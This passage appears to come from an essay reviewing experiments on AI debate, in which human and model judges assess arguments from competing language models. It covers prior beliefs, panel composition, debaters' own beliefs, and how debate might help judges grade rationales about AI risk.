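Rahman and colleagues stress that debate's advantage over a single adviser was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptical ones (4.7 points, which could be chance). But debate itself helped both camps by about 7 points. The advantages differ because mainstream judges did so badly with a single adviser. When they started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptical judges.

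The camps were also almost equally accurate before they heard any arguments. Someone who distrusts vaccines can still know that surgical masks filter better than homemade ones. The judges' general beliefs about COVID-19 therefore can't have affected their answers to these claims very much, so the study provides less evidence than it seems to about overcoming a strong prior.

### Debates that began with a wrong belief

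In a newer study, judges' general beliefs did affect their answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements, for example about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

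The five experiments had 507 participants, but the main result comes from the 92 who each read one debate and then answered the same question. The study also reports results for panels of three, which the researchers formed afterwards from people who had read the same debate. The weighted votes below gave more weight to more confident judges.

| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| All single judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
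| Judges whose general belief was right | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Judges whose general belief was wrong | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| All panels, by weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Panels where most general beliefs were right | 72.2% | 86.1% |
| Panels where most general beliefs were wrong | 19.4% | 44.4% |

Debate led 19 of the 92 single judges to the right answer and 4 away from it. The improvements for single judges and for panels are statistically significant overall, but not within any subgroup. Among the 80 people who heard a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

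In the table, judges who began with a wrong general belief were still right less than half the time after the debate. A panel's make-up also affected accuracy more than the debate did. The debate raised accuracy by only about 19 percentage points, while panels that started with mostly right beliefs were correct 42 points more often after it than panels that started with mostly wrong ones. An organiser who used debates would therefore still have to balance the panel.

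The researchers also asked another 89 people a related question on the same topic instead of the one debated. These participants got 58.4% right, which is not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues think the benefit appears to carry over to related questions, but the result is also compatible with no benefit.

More confident judges were right more often in this study. In the combined data from the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61.3% of answers after the debate were right, compared with 74.0% among judges who were at least 75% confident. Weighting votes by confidence would be riskier in the AI dispute, because the most confident judges may just be those with the strongest priors, and nobody can check whether they are right more often.

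When groups of people discussed the question after the debate, accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after), but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. This is a reason to collect judges' scores before they talk to one another.

### Models as judges of debates

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to models weaker than the debaters. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably knew many of the answers from their training, which left little for a debate to add. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, GPT-4o reached 78.5% while playing people with various backgrounds and beliefs, and the human judges reached 70.1%. That difference means little for the same reason.

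To imitate judges with priors, the researchers told some models to hold the right general belief and others the wrong one. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on a related question about the same topic rose from 88.9% to 96.5% with the right belief and fell from 14.6% to 5.6% with the wrong one. The same debates pushed the two groups further apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved from 3.5% to 20.2% on the debated question even when told to hold the wrong belief. The models were told both to stay in character and to change their minds for strong reasons, so some of the results may reflect how each model interpreted those instructions.

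Some models then discussed the debate in panels of three or seven. The researchers looked at judges who began the discussion in the minority, and compared uniform panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies with diverse panels of several models playing different people.

| Minority judges who changed their answer | Right answer to wrong | Wrong answer to right |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform panel of three | 25.8% | 17.7% |
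| Uniform panel of seven | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Diverse panel of three | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Diverse panel of seven | 11.1% | 27.8% |

On uniform panels, a lone correct judge gave in more readily than a lone mistaken one, despite being more confident on average. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern, though the difference between uniform and diverse panels is statistically clear only for panels of seven. The accuracy of diverse panels of seven also rose from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. When the researchers required uniform panels of three to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

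An organiser who used seven copies of one model as judges would therefore gain little protection against its errors. A mixture of models may be better, but the diverse panels mixed characters as well as models, so it isn't clear which helped. All these minority judges were models, and people on a panel about AI risk might hold out longer, or give in sooner to colleagues they respect.

### When the debaters have beliefs too

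An AI debater may also have a prior belief, which could make it argue one side better than the other. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models about 300 moral and other subjective questions and kept the 145 on which every model answered consistently. The models then debated one another, each arguing both sides of every question, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates. All four won more often when they argued for what they believed.

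The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than telling the truth. But the judge was also a language model, and it tended to choose the same answer to a question regardless of who was debating. In debates where both sides spoke at once, it did so about 84% of the time. The apparent advantage of sincerity could come from the judge agreeing with the debaters. If the judge shared most of their beliefs, debaters would have won more often on their own side even if they had argued both sides equally well.

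A second test suggests that the models argued at least as well for positions they rejected as for those they held. The researchers had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare single arguments that the same debater made for and against the debater's belief. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments *against* that belief as clearer and more relevant, and found more evidence in them, though it may have had biases of its own.

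The original 300 questions came partly from a collection that includes "Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) a threat to humanity?", though that question may not have been among the 145. On the questions they kept from that collection, the researchers could identify only one general pattern, which was that the models prioritised science, innovation and technology. This is at most weak evidence of how those models would lean on AI risk. An organiser of a debate on AI risk could have each model argue both sides and check whether one side does better regardless of which model defends it. The debaters should also speak at the same time, because when they took turns the judge favoured whoever spoke second.

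### Debate without an answer key

In both experiments with human judges, the researchers knew which answers were right, so they could tell that 19 people had corrected themselves and 4 had been misled. If 23 judges changed their minds after a debate about AI catastrophe, nobody could sort them this way. If most of them moved towards the sceptical side, the debate might have exposed a weak argument for high risk, or the sceptical debater might have been more eloquent.

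The judges also differed from the people who grade rationales about AI. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics on which people had weak beliefs, and they suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Someone who had never heard of a supersonic airliner could learn a decisive fact in a hundred words. The concerned and sceptical participants in the 2023 collaboration already knew most of each other's arguments, and eight weeks of discussion barely changed their views.

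Debate may be more useful for the parts of a rationale that raise questions with right answers. Two models could argue over whether the writer reports a safety test's results correctly, or whether the final probability follows arithmetically from the writer's own figures. An organiser could use questions like these to test whether debate makes judges from both camps more accurate, as it did with COVID-19.

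The organiser could also measure whether debate reduces the agreement effect, which doesn't require knowing the true risk. Suppose the two camps differ by 6 points in how much they prefer the high-risk version of a matched pair. Other judges from the same camps could read a debate about the text's reasoning before scoring it. If they were only 2 points apart, the debate would have removed two-thirds of the bias. These judges would also need to keep marking down texts with planted errors, because judges who gave every text the same score would show no bias either.
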